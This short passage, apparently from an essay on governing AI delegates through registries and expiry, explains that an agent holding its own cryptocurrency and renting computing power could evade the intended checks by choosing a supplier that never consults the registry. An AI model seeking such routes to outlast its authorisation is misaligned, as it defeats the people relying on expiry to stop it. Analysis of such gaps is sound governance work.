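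Ruth's delegate can't do much without a bank, a broker and a land registry, and each of them can refuse it. An agent that holds its own cryptocurrency and spends it on rented computing power may need none of them. Expiry would then stop the agent only if its supplier checked the agent's entry in the registry before accepting another payment, and the agent could look for a supplier that doesn't check.
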